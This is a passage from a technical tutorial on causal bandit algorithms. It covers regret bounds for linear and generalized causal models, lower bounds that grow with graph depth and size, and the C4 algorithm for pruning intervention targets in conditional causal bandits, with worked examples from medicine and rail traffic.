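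The paper illustrates the bound with an example in which a patient's age Z affects both a treatment X and an outcome Y, and X also affects Y. Nobody can set age, so the three arms are do(), do(X=0) and do(X=1). With uniform priors, do() is best with probability 0.08, and the other two are each best with probability 0.46. The entropy of which arm is best is then 0.92, compared with 1.10 if all three were equally likely to be best. At T = 10,000, the lower entropy reduces the bound only from 128 to 117.

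The bound still grows with the number of arms because it does not include the benefit of sharing. Without further assumptions, it can't include this benefit, because an ordinary bandit with K unrelated arms is a special case of the problem. The C-UCB bound of order $\sqrt{k^nT}$ does not grow with the number of arms, but only because the learner knows the parent distributions in advance.

The paper's experiments do show a benefit from sharing. The baselines, which again used only the POMIS arms, were UCB, Thompson sampling and a causal method modeled on Lee and Bareinboim's weighted estimates. Over 500 runs on each of three graphs, with 3, 4 and 9 arms, causal Thompson sampling had lower average regret than the baselines, and information-directed sampling had the lowest. The 3-arm problem uses the age and treatment graph, with mean rewards of about 0.55 for do(X=1), 0.45 for do() and 0.41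 for do(X=0).

In practice, the learner has to estimate the information gains from random samples of models, which weakens the guarantee. The experiments used 1,000 samples per round. With that many samples and three arms, the proven margin of error on an information gain is 1.39, but the gain itself cannot exceed 0.69 when the reward is 0 or 1. The regret bound for the sampled version may therefore be vacuous at this sample size, so the evidence for using it comes from the simulations.

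## Large graphs: assuming a form for the effects

The methods so far work best when the reward has few parents. With twenty binary parents there are about a million parent settings, and C-UCB would have to estimate a separate mean reward for each. Feng, Xiong and Chen (2023), in *Combinatorial Causal Bandits without Graph Skeleton*, prove that no algorithm can escape this kind of cost in general. Let n be the number of binary variables besides the reward. For every algorithm there is a model on which

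$$R_T \ge \frac{\sqrt{2^nT}}{8e} \;\text{ if } T \ge \tfrac{16}{3}(2^n-1), \qquad R_T \ge \frac{T}{16e} \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

With n = 10, the threshold is about 5,500 rounds. With n = 20, it is about 5.6 million, and in any shorter experiment the worst-case loss is at least 0.023 per round. This loss is small, but it doesn't shrink as the learner collects data.

### A reward that depends on one secret combination

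The proof uses a graph in which all n variables are independent fair coins, each with an arrow directly into the reward. The learner can set nothing, set one variable, or set all n. In a rough version of the argument, the mean reward is ½ for every combination of values except one, where it is ½ + Δ.

An arm that sets every variable tests a single combination. Under do(), the learner sees a random combination each round, so the secret combination appears with probability $2^{-n}$. Setting one variable to the right value only doubles that chance. Observation is therefore no quicker than trying the combinations one by one.

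The learner must try a combination for about $1/\Delta^2$ rounds to detect an advantage of $\Delta$, so checking all $2^n$ combinations takes about $2^n/\Delta^2$ rounds. If $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{2^n/T}$, the learner runs out of rounds before it finds the right combination. It then loses about $\Delta$ in most rounds, for a total of about $\sqrt{2^nT}$. When $T$ is much smaller than $2^n$, the learner has too few rounds to find even a large advantage, and regret grows linearly in $T$.

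The two earlier remedies, pruning arms and using known distributions of the parents, don't help here. Every variable is a parent of the reward, so pruning leaves all $2^n$ arms that set every variable. Each parent is a fair coin flip in all the hard cases, so knowing their distributions would not improve a learner's performance.

Few real systems give a reward for only one combination in a million. If each of the twenty variables adds its own contribution to the mean reward, the learner has to estimate only twenty weights and a constant rather than a million separate means, and every round gives evidence about all of them. The methods below all assume something similar about how each variable depends on its parents.

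### Linear effects and soft interventions

Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a constant and independent noise:

$$X_i = \nu_i + \sum_{j \in pa(i)} b_{ji}X_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

The variables can be continuous, and there are no hidden confounders. The learner knows the graph but not the weights or constants. Each variable has a normal set of weights and an altered set, and a soft intervention switches it to the altered set. For example, an advertising platform might replace the algorithm that predicts click rates.

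An arm is a choice of which variables to alter, so N variables give $2^N$ arms. N includes the reward, whose mechanism can also change. The rule of fixing the reward's parents no longer applies, because changes further upstream can still affect the reward through a softly altered parent.

Consider the chain Z → X → Y without confounding, where only Z has a nonzero constant:

| Quantity | Normal | Altered |
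|---|---|---|
| Mean of Z | 1 | 2 |
| Weight of Z in X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Weight of X in Y | 1 | 0.6 |

An arm's mean reward is the product of the three numbers that apply under that arm. The best arm alters Z and X but not Y, and has a mean of 2 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The means of all eight arms depend on only six numbers, and the learner could estimate all six from two arms, the one that alters nothing and the one that alters everything.

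In a larger graph, the mean reward is a sum over all directed paths that end at the reward. Each path contributes the constant of its first variable multiplied by the weights along the way:

$$\mu_a = \sum_{\text{paths } p} \nu_{\text{start}(p)} \prod_{(j \to i) \in p} b_{ji}.$$

The constants and weights take their normal or altered values, depending on the arm.

### LinSEM-UCB: optimism along paths

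Varıcı and colleagues' algorithm, LinSEM-UCB, puts its confidence margins on the weights rather than on the arms. In each round, the learner does the following:

1. For each variable, regress its value on its parents' values twice, once over the rounds in which it was altered and once over the others. This makes 2N regressions.
2. Around each estimated weight vector, form a confidence set of vectors that are consistent with the data. The set is narrow in directions where the parents have varied a lot and wide where they have varied little.
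3. For each arm, choose one vector from each relevant confidence set so as to make the mean reward as high as possible. That highest value is the arm's index.
4. Play the arm with the highest index and observe all the variables.

Suppose the confidence intervals for the best arm's three numbers in the chain are 1.9 to 2.1, 0.7 to 0.9, and 0.9 to 1.1. The index is 2.1 × 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 2.08, which is 30% above the true mean, although no upper limit is more than 12.5% above its true value. Because these errors compound along a path, regret grows with the depth of the graph.

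Let d be the largest number of parents of any variable and L the length of the longest directed path. The regret of LinSEM-UCB is at most of order

$$d^{L+1/2}\sqrt{NT},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Each extra level of depth multiplies the bound by about d. Half of that, a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, comes from the size of the confidence set for d weights, and the rest comes from adding up the errors of d parents.

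An unstructured bandit with $2^N$ arms has a bound of order $\sqrt{2^NT}$. Dividing both bounds by $\sqrt{T}$ leaves these factors:

| d | L | N | Linear model, $d^{L+1/2}\sqrt{N}$ | Unstructured, $\sqrt{2^N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 44 | 181 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 51 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 296 | 1,048,576 |

The linear model gives no gain at N = 10, but at N = 20 its bound is about twenty times smaller. The N = 20 comparison slightly overstates the linear model's advantage. With d = 2 and L = 3, the reward can have at most 2 parents, 4 grandparents and 8 great-grandparents, so at most 15 of the 20 variables matter, counting the reward itself. An unstructured learner that first dropped the other five would have the factors in the second row. The advantage becomes very large only in graphs wide enough for the reward to have many ancestors.

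The ignored logarithms are also large, because the proof raises the radius of the confidence sets to the power L + 1. Suppose d = 2, L = 3, N = 20 and T = 10,000, the weight vectors have length at most 1, and the vector of all the variables has length at most 5. The term raised to the fourth power is then about 9.7, which contributes a factor of about 9,000. The full bound is far above 100,000, the most the learner could lose under these limits. The result therefore shows how regret scales with the size of the graph, but it gives no useful guarantee for an experiment of this length.

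### Computing the index, and the Thompson sampling version

Step 3 is hard. Varıcı and colleagues know of no closed-form solution, and the learner has to solve the problem again for every arm. In the chain it was easy because all the numbers were positive, so the upper ends of the intervals gave the highest product. When weights can have either sign and a variable lies on several paths, raising one weight may increase the expected reward through one path and reduce it through another.

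LinSEM-TS, the Thompson sampling version, avoids this optimization by drawing the weights at random and putting them into the path formula. Its Bayesian regret has a bound of the same order, and it doesn't require T or a limit on the size of the variables as inputs. It still has to evaluate $2^N$ arms per round, which is about a million when N = 20.

The experiments used a faster version of the algorithm with Gaussian distributions. The theorems do not cover this version because they require bounded weights and noise. On a graph with two layers of three variables above the reward, which gives 128 arms, it had much lower regret over 5,000 rounds than ordinary UCB. On random graphs with five to nine variables, UCB's regret grew exponentially with the number of variables, while the causal algorithm's regret stayed much lower.

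Varıcı and colleagues also ran their algorithm with the distributions of the reward's parents known in advance. Depth then mattered much less, which supports the explanation that errors compound along paths. The only baseline was UCB, so these simulations don't show how much of the benefit came from the linear assumption and how much from observing the other variables.

### How much of the cost of depth is unavoidable

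Lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid some exponential dependence on depth, so the factor $d^L$ is not solely a weakness of the algorithm or its proof.

Varıcı and colleagues prove their lower bound using a graph with L layers of d variables, where each variable affects everything in the next layer and the last layer affects the reward. A variable in the first layer reaches the reward along $d^{L-1}$ paths. Two models that differ in a single weight are hard to tell apart from the data, but the difference spreads along all these paths and changes which arm is best. Any learner therefore has regret of at least order $d^{L/2-2}\sqrt{T}$ in one of the two models.

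Yan and Tajer (2024), in *Linear Causal Bandits*, raise the lower bound to order $d^{L-3/2}\sqrt{T}$. Their algorithm, GA-LCB, has regret at most of order $d^{L-1/2}\sqrt{T}$ when the graph is known, so the two bounds differ only by a factor of $d$. For $d = 2$ and $L = 3$, the factors in front of $\sqrt{T}$ are 2.8 and 5.7.

These exponents are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Yan and Tajer limit each weight to 1, while Varıcı and colleagues limit the length of each variable's weight vector. If that length is at most 1, d equal weights can each be at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, so effects shrink along a path instead of passing through at full strength. Under their assumption, Yan and Tajer give LinSEM-UCB's bound as $d^{2L-3/2}\sqrt{NT}$, or about $23\sqrt{NT}$ in the same example.

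Part of the exponential factor also reflects the scale of the reward. If all the weights in the layered graph equal 1, a change of 1 in the first layer changes the reward by $d^{L-1}$. The range of possible rewards therefore grows with depth, and so would the regret of a bandit algorithm that ignores the graph's structure. Only wide, shallow graphs avoid this growth. With twenty parents and L = 1, as in the graph used to prove the exponential lower bound, the GA-LCB factor is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, compared with $\sqrt{2^{20}} = 1{,}024$ when the effects can take any form.

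GA-LCB also uses less computation to be optimistic. It estimates each arm's mean reward and attaches a margin, instead of searching for the best-case weights. It computes the margin one variable at a time, causes before effects. A variable's margin is the sum of its parents' margins plus a term for the uncertainty in its own regression.

The algorithm works in stages, halving a tolerance from one stage to the next. In each stage, the learner plays arms whose margins exceed the tolerance until none remain. It then discards every arm whose index is more than twice the tolerance below the highest index, and starts the next stage.

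The new method removes the difficult optimization within each arm, and each margin takes only polynomial time to compute. Yan and Tajer describe the algorithm as scalable, but its pseudocode still loops over every surviving arm, and in the first stage all $2^N$ survive.

### Binary variables and a limit on how many to set

Engineers who tune a large system, or doctors who combine drugs, may be able to change only a few variables at a time. Feng and Chen (2022), in *Combinatorial Causal Bandits*, study a learner that can set at most K variables per round by hard interventions. (K is no longer the number of arms.) All variables are binary, and each has a probability of being 1 that depends on a weighted sum of its parents:

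$$P(X=1 \mid pa(X)) = f_X(\theta_X \cdot pa(X)),$$

apart from a noise term with mean zero. The weights $\theta_X$ are unknown and lie between 0 and 1, and the function $f_X$ is known and increasing. Models of this form are called binary generalized linear models. They include some standard models of how influence spreads through a social network.

Since no effect is negative, setting a variable to 1 is never worse than setting it to 0 or leaving it alone. The learner only has to choose which K variables to set to 1.

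One of Feng and Chen's test problems has six variables that can be set, all of them direct causes of the reward, and K = 3. Each variable is 1 with some natural probability p, and adds its weight w to the probability of the reward when it is 1. Setting it to 1 therefore raises the mean reward by (1 − p)w:

| Variable | Natural probability p | Weight w | Gain from setting it to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
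| $X_2$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| $X_3$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| $X_4$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| $X_5$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| $X_6$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| $X_7$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The best choice is $X_3$, $X_4$ and $X_5$, which raises the mean reward from 0.32 to 0.84. An ordinary bandit algorithm would treat the 20 possible sets as unrelated, while a learner that is given the form of the model needs to estimate only these twelve numbers.

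The algorithm, BGLM-OFU, first observes the system without intervening. It then estimates each variable's weights by maximum likelihood, forms confidence sets as LinSEM-UCB does, and plays the set of variables with the highest best-case reward. With n variables, each with at most D parents, its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{n\,M}{\kappa}\sqrt{DT}\,\log T,$$

where κ and M are the smallest and largest slopes of the functions $f_X$.

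This bound does not depend exponentially on depth. One way to sample the variables is to draw a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each and set the variable to 1 if its probability exceeds the threshold. If the true and estimated weights are run with the same thresholds, the two runs first diverge at a variable whose threshold falls between its probabilities under the two sets of weights. The chance of the threshold falling there is the difference between those probabilities. Once the runs have diverged, the reward can differ by at most 1, so the errors of the variables add up instead of multiplying.

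For n = 20 and D = 2, with both slopes equal to 1, the leading factor $n\sqrt{D}$ is about 28. For an unstructured bandit, the factor is about 14 with K = 2 (190 sets) and 125 with K = 5 (15,504 sets). Again, the structure helps only when there are many arms, though these figures ignore constants and logarithms.

The guarantee also assumes that the functions are smooth, that their slopes stay above κ, and that each parent has some minimum chance of being 0 and of being 1 whatever the values of the other parents. The initial observation phase can be long, since its length grows with $1/\kappa^4$ for nonlinear functions. The regret from this phase drops out of the bound only because the bound applies to very large T.

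For probabilities that are linear in the parents, a second algorithm, BLM-LR, uses linear regression. It needs neither the observation phase nor the condition on the parents' chances, but its bound has an extra factor of n. The linear case also allows some hidden variables, because the learner can replace a chain that runs through them with a single weight. It does not allow a hidden variable that affects both an observed variable and one of that variable's descendants through hidden paths, so it excludes the confounder of X and Y in the running example.

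Choosing the best set is NP-hard even if the learner knows all the weights, so no efficient method is likely to exist for every case. For linear models without hidden variables, Feng and Chen find the optimistic choice by checking every set of K variables. For each set, they compute the highest plausible probability of each variable in causal order. A formula gives the answer at each step, because raising a parent's probability never lowers its child's. This is practical for small K, but the number of sets grows quickly.

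In Feng and Chen's simulations, both algorithms had much lower regret than UCB and ε-greedy. With K = 2 and four, six or eight variables to choose from, their regret after 2,000 rounds stayed below 20, while the baselines' regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of arms. But these problems had at most 28 arms, far fewer than the problems that motivate the method. Feng and Chen also cut the algorithms' confidence radius to a tenth of its theoretical value and limited the observation phase to 1% of the rounds. One version of UCB had a similarly reduced radius, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but it does not test the algorithms that the theorems describe.

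### Smooth effects of any known form

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions*, replace the weighted sum with

$$X_i = f_i(pa_i; a_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $a_i$ describes the soft intervention on the variable. It can be a switch or a continuous dial, so there may be infinitely many arms. The learner knows the graph and a class of functions that contains each $f_i$, such as quadratic functions or neural networks of a given size. The functions must be bounded, and there must be a limit on how strongly each one can amplify a change in its parents.

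For each variable, their algorithm, GCB-UCB, finds the function in the class that best fits the data. The variable's confidence set contains every function in the class whose predictions on the past data are close to those of the best fit. The learner then plays the intervention with the highest mean reward that some combination of functions from these sets allows.

The regret bound depends on two measures of how flexible the class is. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one can still surprise the learner, because two functions that nearly agree on all the earlier inputs may differ on the next. The covering number is how many functions it takes to approximate every function in the class to a given accuracy. Writing these as dim and cn, the bound is of order

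$$\Lambda\,d^{L-1}\sqrt{T \cdot \mathrm{dim} \cdot \log(NT\,\mathrm{cn})}.$$

Here Λ is the product of the largest amplification at each level of the graph after the first. If every mechanism can double a change, Λ is $2^{L-1}$. The number of arms does not appear, and the number of variables appears only inside a logarithm.

For linear functions, the bound is about $\Lambda d^L\sqrt{T}$, without the factor of $\sqrt{N}$ in the LinSEM-UCB bound. For quadratic functions, it is about $\Lambda d^{L+1}\sqrt{T}$. The corresponding lower bounds are of order $\Lambda d^{L/2-1}\sqrt{T}$ and $\Lambda\sqrt{T}$, so a large gap remains in both cases.

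For a very flexible class, the optimistic step requires a search over infinitely many functions, which no general method can solve. The regret theorem assumes only that a best choice exists, not that there is a way to find it. If a finite list of parameters describes the class, the learner can attempt the search numerically. The experiments used the Thompson sampling version, GCB-TS, but with neural networks even this version required approximations, both in fitting the functions and in drawing them at random.

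On layered graphs, regret grew exponentially with depth, as the bounds suggest. Its growth with the number of parents was closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. Yan and colleagues' algorithm, GCB-TS, was also compared with LinSEM-UCB and ordinary UCB. When the true effects were quadratic, the regret of the other two algorithms grew linearly with the number of rounds. LinSEM-UCB failed because the system was not linear, and UCB failed because extreme rewards made its averages unreliable. When the effects were linear, LinSEM-UCB had the lowest regret and GCB-TS was only slightly worse. In these tests, wrongly assuming linear effects therefore increased regret much more than allowing for curvature that was not there.

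## Finding the single variable worth controlling when its value can respond to observations

So far the learner has fixed every detail of an arm before the round begins. In practice, people often observe before they act. For example, a rail traffic controller who can delay one train by a few minutes will first check which other trains are running late. The delay is then a conditional intervention, which sets a variable's value by a rule that depends on observations instead of fixing it in advance.

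Allowing rules greatly increases the number of arms. A rule for a binary variable picks 0 or 1 for each context. With k binary context variables there are $2^k$ contexts, so there are $2^{2^k}$ rules. Four context variables give 65,536 rules for a single target, and five give about 4.3 billion.

In *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits*, Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues use the graph to find which variables could be worth controlling, then use a bandit algorithm to learn what value to give the chosen variable in each context.

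### The conditional causal bandit

In each round of a conditional causal bandit, the learner chooses one variable X, observes its context $\mathbf{C}_X$, and sets X to $g(\mathbf{C}_X)$. The rule g can be any function, and a hard intervention is the special case in which g is constant. The learner knows the graph but not the equations. Simoes and colleagues make three assumptions:

- There are no hidden confounders.
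- When the learner sets X, it has already observed all of X's ancestors. It may also have observed other variables, but none that X affects.
- Context stays available. If W is an ancestor of X, the learner can use everything in W's context when it sets X.

The railway fits the last two assumptions well. By the time the controller decides how long to hold a train, the earlier delays that affect that train have already happened, and they remain on record.

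In a conditional causal bandit, the learner chooses the variable before it sees the context. In a contextual bandit it sees the context first, so its choice of variable can depend on the context. Suppose A and B are binary variables that are both 0 unless the learner sets them, and a visible fair coin decides whether the reward equals A or B. A learner that must choose its variable before seeing the coin can get a mean reward of at most 0.5, since it will choose the wrong variable half the time. A learner that sees the coin first can get a reward of 1 every time. A learner with zero regret in a conditional causal bandit could therefore still get only half the reward available to one that sees the context before choosing.

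### When one variable makes another unnecessary

A variable X is superior to W if, in every model that fits the graph, the best rule for X gives at least as high a mean reward as the best rule for W:

$$\max_g \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=g(\mathbf{C}_X))] \;\ge\; \max_h \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(W=h(\mathbf{C}_W))].$$

The graph is enough to determine whether one variable is superior to another. If W is an ancestor of the reward, X is superior to W exactly when every directed path from W to the reward passes through X. If W is not an ancestor of the reward, controlling it does not affect the reward, so every other variable is superior to it.

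The reason is that a rule for X can match the reward of any rule for W. Suppose every path from W to the reward passes through X, and take any rule h for W. When we set X, everything h uses is still available, so we can work out what value h would have given W and set X to the value it would then have taken. Since W affects the reward only through X, the reward is the same as if we had controlled W.

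In their proof, Simoes and colleagues copy the value of X exactly, but X may also depend on noise that can't be determined from the context. The argument still works if we copy the distribution of X instead. For each combination of values of the context variables that W does not affect, we draw X at random from the distribution it would have had under h. With no hidden confounders, this gives the same mean reward as h. That mean is an average over values of X, so choosing the best value in each context does at least as well. The argument only shows that a good enough rule for X exists. The learner doesn't have to copy the distribution, which would require knowing the equations.

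The running example becomes a case of this if the learner can observe U. The graph then has ordinary arrows from U to X and from U to Y, and every path from Z to the reward still passes through X. A rule that sets X equal to U with probability 0.9 gives the same mean reward as do(Z=0), and a rule that always sets X equal to U does better. Z was the better target when the learner could only set variables to constants, so a ranking of variables for hard interventions may not hold for conditional interventions.

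The condition on paths is also necessary. Suppose some path from W to the reward avoids X. In one model that fits the graph, each variable on that path copies the one before it, and no other arrow has any effect. If W is normally 0, setting it to 1 raises the reward from 0 to 1, but no rule for X changes the reward.

Simoes and colleagues also prove that the same ordering of variables applies to hard interventions when the learner knows the value of every noise term. Observations then add no information, so a constant does as well as a rule that responds to them. This lets them simplify their other proofs by comparing constants with the noise held fixed.

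Superiority depends only on how good the best rules are, not on how long the learner needs to find them. If U is visible in the running example, the learner has only two constants to try for Z, but 16 possible rules for X based on Z and U. In a short experiment, the learner might earn more by controlling Z. This is a general problem, because the context of the superior variable X includes W and everything in W's context.

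### Why the reward parents are not enough

If the learner could set several variables at once, it could fix all the parents of the reward, which is always best when there are no hidden confounders. When it can set only one, a variable further upstream may be a better choice than a parent.

Suppose passengers make their connection only if trains A and B are both on time. Both wait for train X, so they are on time exactly when X is, which happens in 60% of rounds. If the controller can make only one train punctual, choosing A gives a success rate of 60%, because B still waits for X. Seeing that X is late doesn't help, because controlling A has no effect on B. Making X punctual gives a success rate of 100%.

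An earlier train that affects A and B only by delaying X is not worth considering, since X is superior to it. But the search does not always stop at X. Consider a graph with these arrows:

$$W \to Z,\quad Z \to X,\quad Z \to B,\quad X \to A,\quad X \to B,\quad V \to A,\quad A \to Y,\quad B \to Y.$$

The reward's parents are A and B, and X affects both. Z affects B directly as well as through X. In one model for this graph, Z is 1 in 10% of rounds, X copies Z, and A copies X. B is 1 only if Z and X are both 1, and the reward is 1 only if A and B are both 1. Setting Z to 1 gives a reward in every round. No rule for X, A or B gives a reward in more than 10% of rounds, because none of them can make A and B both 1 when Z is 0.

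In another model for the same graph, X could be the best target because it does not depend on Z and it determines A and B. The learner has to consider both targets.

### The smallest set that is always sufficient

The minimal globally interventionally superior set (mGISS) is the smallest set of variables such that every variable outside it has a superior one inside it. It always includes a best single variable to control, whatever the equations are.

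This set is unique if the reward has at least one parent. Two different ancestors of the reward cannot be superior to each other, because each would have to be downstream of the other and the graph has no cycles. The mGISS is therefore exactly the set of ancestors that no other variable is superior to.

By the main theorem, a variable belongs to the mGISS if it is a reward parent, or if it has directed paths to two different reward parents that share only the variable itself. In the graph above, X qualifies through the paths X → A and X → B, and Z qualifies through Z → X → A and Z → B. W fails because all its paths go through Z, and V fails because its only path leads to A.

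Every variable that passes must stay in the mGISS because it is strictly the best single target in some model, much as each POMIS is the best set to fix in some model. For a variable with separate paths to two parents of the reward, Simoes and colleagues build a model in which each variable on those paths copies the one before it, and the reward is high only if both parents are 1. Normally both are 0. Controlling a variable partway along one path leaves the other parent at 0, so only the variable where the paths begin can set both to 1. For a parent of the reward, they use a simpler model in which that parent outweighs all the others together.

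We can discard every variable that fails, because all paths from it first reach the mGISS at the same member, and that member is superior to it. If two paths first reached different members, the last variable they had in common would have separate routes to two members, which would make it a member too. This contradicts the fact that neither path had reached a member by that point.

The more familiar lowest common ancestor would not have worked here. It is a common ancestor of two variables with no other common ancestor below it, where each variable counts as an ancestor of itself. If X directly affects two parents of the reward, A and B, and A also affects B, then the lowest common ancestor of A and B is A. This rule would therefore exclude X, which may be the best target.

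### Running C4 by hand

Checking every pair of paths in a large graph would take too long. Simoes and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called C4, short for "Closure Computation via Children with Multiple Connectors". It gives each ancestor of the reward a connector, which is the first member of the mGISS that we reach by following the arrows from that variable. A member is its own connector. The algorithm works as follows:

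1. Keep every reward parent, and make each one its own connector.
2. Go through the reward's other ancestors, taking effects before their causes.
3. For each variable, list the connectors of its children, ignoring the reward and any child that is not an ancestor of the reward.
4. If the list contains only one connector, drop the variable and give it that connector. If it contains two or more, keep the variable and make it its own connector.

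For the graph above, the steps are:

| Variable | Connectors of its children | Its own connector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (reward parent) | A | Keep |
| B | (reward parent) | B | Keep |
| V | A | A | Drop |
| X | A, B | X | Keep |
| Z | X, B | Z | Keep |
| W | Z | Z | Drop |

The mGISS is {A, B, X, Z}. A dropped variable's connector is the variable to control instead, so A replaces V and Z replaces W. Z stays even though both of its children lead to B, because X is its own connector and the list in Z's row therefore contains two different names.

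C4 visits each variable and each arrow once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of variables plus the number of arrows. For the experiments, the first version of the paper also describes a shortcut that stops checking a variable's children once it finds two different connectors.

### Choosing a target for kidney treatment

Simoes and colleagues illustrate the method with a doctor who wants to maximize a patient's kidney function after three weeks. The doctor can act on weight, blood pressure or blood flow through the kidneys. Because of side effects, the patient can take medication for only one week, so the doctor must choose both what to treat and when. Each measurement at each time is a separate variable in the graph.

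The mGISS contains four variables: weight at the start of the first week, weight at the end of the first week, weight at the end of the second week, and renal blood flow at the end of the second week. It excludes blood pressure at every time point, as well as earlier renal blood flow, because in this graph a rule for one of these four variables can provide any benefit that controlling them would.

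The result holds only if the doctor can respond to measurements. A rule for blood flow in the second week can use everything recorded in the first, which is why it can replace a treatment given earlier. If the doctor had to fix every dose in advance, the comparison between variables would no longer be valid, as the running example showed for X and Z.

The example is also idealized because it assumes the doctor can set each measurement to any value. Real drugs shift weight or blood flow by uncertain amounts and may affect several variables at once.

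### How much the pruning removes

To see how many variables C4 removes, Simoes and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs for each combination of four sizes and four densities. They measured density by the expected degree, the average number of arrows into and out of a variable. A graph with 500 variables has about 500 arrows at degree 2 and 2,750 at degree 11. In each graph, the reward was the variable with the most ancestors.

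The table shows the average share of the reward's ancestors that remained:

| Number of variables | Expected degree | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 17% |
| 500 | 5 | 29% |
| 500 | 8 | 62% |
| 500 | 11 | 77% |
| 300 | 5 | 35% |
| 100 | 5 | 47% |
| 20 | 5 | 70% |

Pruning works best in sparse graphs because each extra arrow can give a variable a second route to the reward parents. At a fixed degree, larger graphs are sparser: any two variables are less likely to have an arrow between them. These percentages exclude variables that are not ancestors of the reward, which the learner could discard without C4.

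Real networks tend to be sparse. Simoes and colleagues tested most of the networks in bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a public collection of models from medicine, engineering and other fields, treating their arrows as causal. Every network they tested had an average degree below 4. LINK, one of the larger networks, has 724 variables and 1,125 arrows, for an average degree of 3.1. PIGS has 441 variables and 592 arrows, for an average of 2.7.

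C4 removed more than 90% of the candidates in some of the largest networks. Even in the random graphs with 500 variables and degree 2, it removed only 83% on average. Size may explain part of the difference, but real systems may also have more bottlenecks, where many causes act through a single variable.

bnlearn's *asia*, a small model of lung disease, is easy to check by hand. Suppose the reward is being free of shortness of breath. Its parents are bronchitis and a variable that records whether the patient has tuberculosis or lung cancer. A visit to Asia affects only the risk of tuberculosis, while smoking affects the risks of both lung cancer and bronchitis. C4 keeps the two reward parents and smoking, and drops the visit, tuberculosis and lung cancer. That leaves three of the six ancestors. Smoking stays because it reaches the two reward parents by separate routes.

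Simoes and colleagues also tested a graph of train delays from ProRail, which controls traffic on the Dutch railways. Each variable is the delay of one train at one place and time. Arrows link successive delays of the same train and delays of trains that use the same platform. If a delay can spread only along its own train's route, the next delay on that route is superior to it. A delay that also holds up a second train may be worth controlling if it then reaches the reward parents by two separate paths.

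The percentages are based on the number of variables, so they can greatly overstate the share of rules that pruning removes. In the graph from the C4 example, suppose all variables are binary and each variable's context consists only of its ancestors. A has four ancestors and therefore 65,536 rules, while B has 256, X has 16 and Z has 4. W and V have no ancestors, so each has just two constant rules. Dropping W and V removes a third of the variables but only 4 of the 65,816 rules. The learner no longer spends rounds on them, but it still has to find a good rule for whichever variable it controls.

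## Running a separate bandit for each observed context

C4 shortens the list of variables worth controlling, but the learner still needs a good rule for setting one of them. The simplest approach is to run a separate bandit algorithm for each context. Each copy learns which value works best in its own context, and their choices together make up the rule.

### Regret when the learner sees a context

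When the learner can observe context before acting, the benchmark for regret changes from the best fixed action to the best rule for choosing an action based on the context. In the running example, U is a fair coin flip, and the reward is 1 if X equals U and 0 otherwise. If the learner sees U before setting X, the rule X = U earns 1 in every round, while any constant earns 0.5 on average. An algorithm that ignores U can settle on the best constant and have almost no regret by the earlier definition. Compared with the best rule, it loses 0.5 per round on average, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

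Write $\mu_x(c)$ for the mean reward of setting X to x in context c, and $C_t$ and $x_t$ for the context and the chosen value in round t. Regret relative to the best rule is

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_x \mu_x(C_t) - \mu_{x_t}(C_t)\Big)\right].$$

The best rule is at least as good as the best constant, and the two tie only if a single value is best in every context. In that case, an algorithm that ignores the context learns faster.

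In a conditional bandit, unlike a contextual one, the learner chooses which variable to intervene on before it sees the context. As *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* points out, a conditional bandit is therefore a collection of contextual bandits, one for each variable, and pruning a variable removes its contextual bandit. If there is only one variable to intervene on, the two problems are the same.

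### One UCB rule per context

Suppose X has K possible values and its context has C possible values. The learner runs C copies of UCB, one per context. When context c occurs, the learner uses only the copy for c, whose averages, play counts and round counter cover only the earlier rounds with that context.

Running a separate UCB bandit in each context avoids treating each of the $K^C$ possible rules as an arm. The best rule picks the best value in each context, so per-context UCB needs only one average for each value in each context, or $CK$ in total. With ten binary ancestors and $K = 2$, there are $C = 1{,}024$ contexts and 2,048 averages.

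The regret bound follows from the one for ordinary UCB. Let $T_c$ be the number of rounds with context c. Setting X does not affect its context, so each copy faces an ordinary bandit with K arms and $T_c$ rounds. Its regret is at most about $\sqrt{8KT_c\ln T}$. The counts $T_c$ add up to T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$R_T \lesssim \sum_c\sqrt{8KT_c\ln T} \le \sqrt{8CKT\ln T}.$$

The regret is therefore of order $\sqrt{CKT}$, up to a logarithmic factor. If the contexts are equally common and unrelated, no algorithm can do much better, because the lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT_c}$ applies within each context.

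This works well when there are few contexts. If U is the only context variable in the coin example, each of the two copies has one inferior arm with a gap of 1. The gap-dependent UCB1 bound then limits total regret to about 145 over 10,000 rounds, compared with a regret of 5,000 from ignoring U.

With ten binary ancestors and K = 2, the leading term $\sqrt{CKT}$ is about 4,500 at T = 10,000. Including the constant and the logarithm raises the bound to about 39,000, which is more than the maximum possible regret. If the contexts are equally likely, each occurs only about ten times.

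Suppose the ten ancestors are U and nine other fair coins that have no effect. In each context, UCB tries both values once before it uses rewards to choose between them. About 900 of the first 1,000 rounds are the first or second occurrence of some context, so the learner has lost about 450 by then, only slightly less than the 500 it would have lost by ignoring the context. By round 10,000 it has lost about 1,900, compared with 5,000 if it had ignored the context. A learner that knew to look only at U would have lost less than 145, so leaving useless variables out of the context can greatly reduce the loss.

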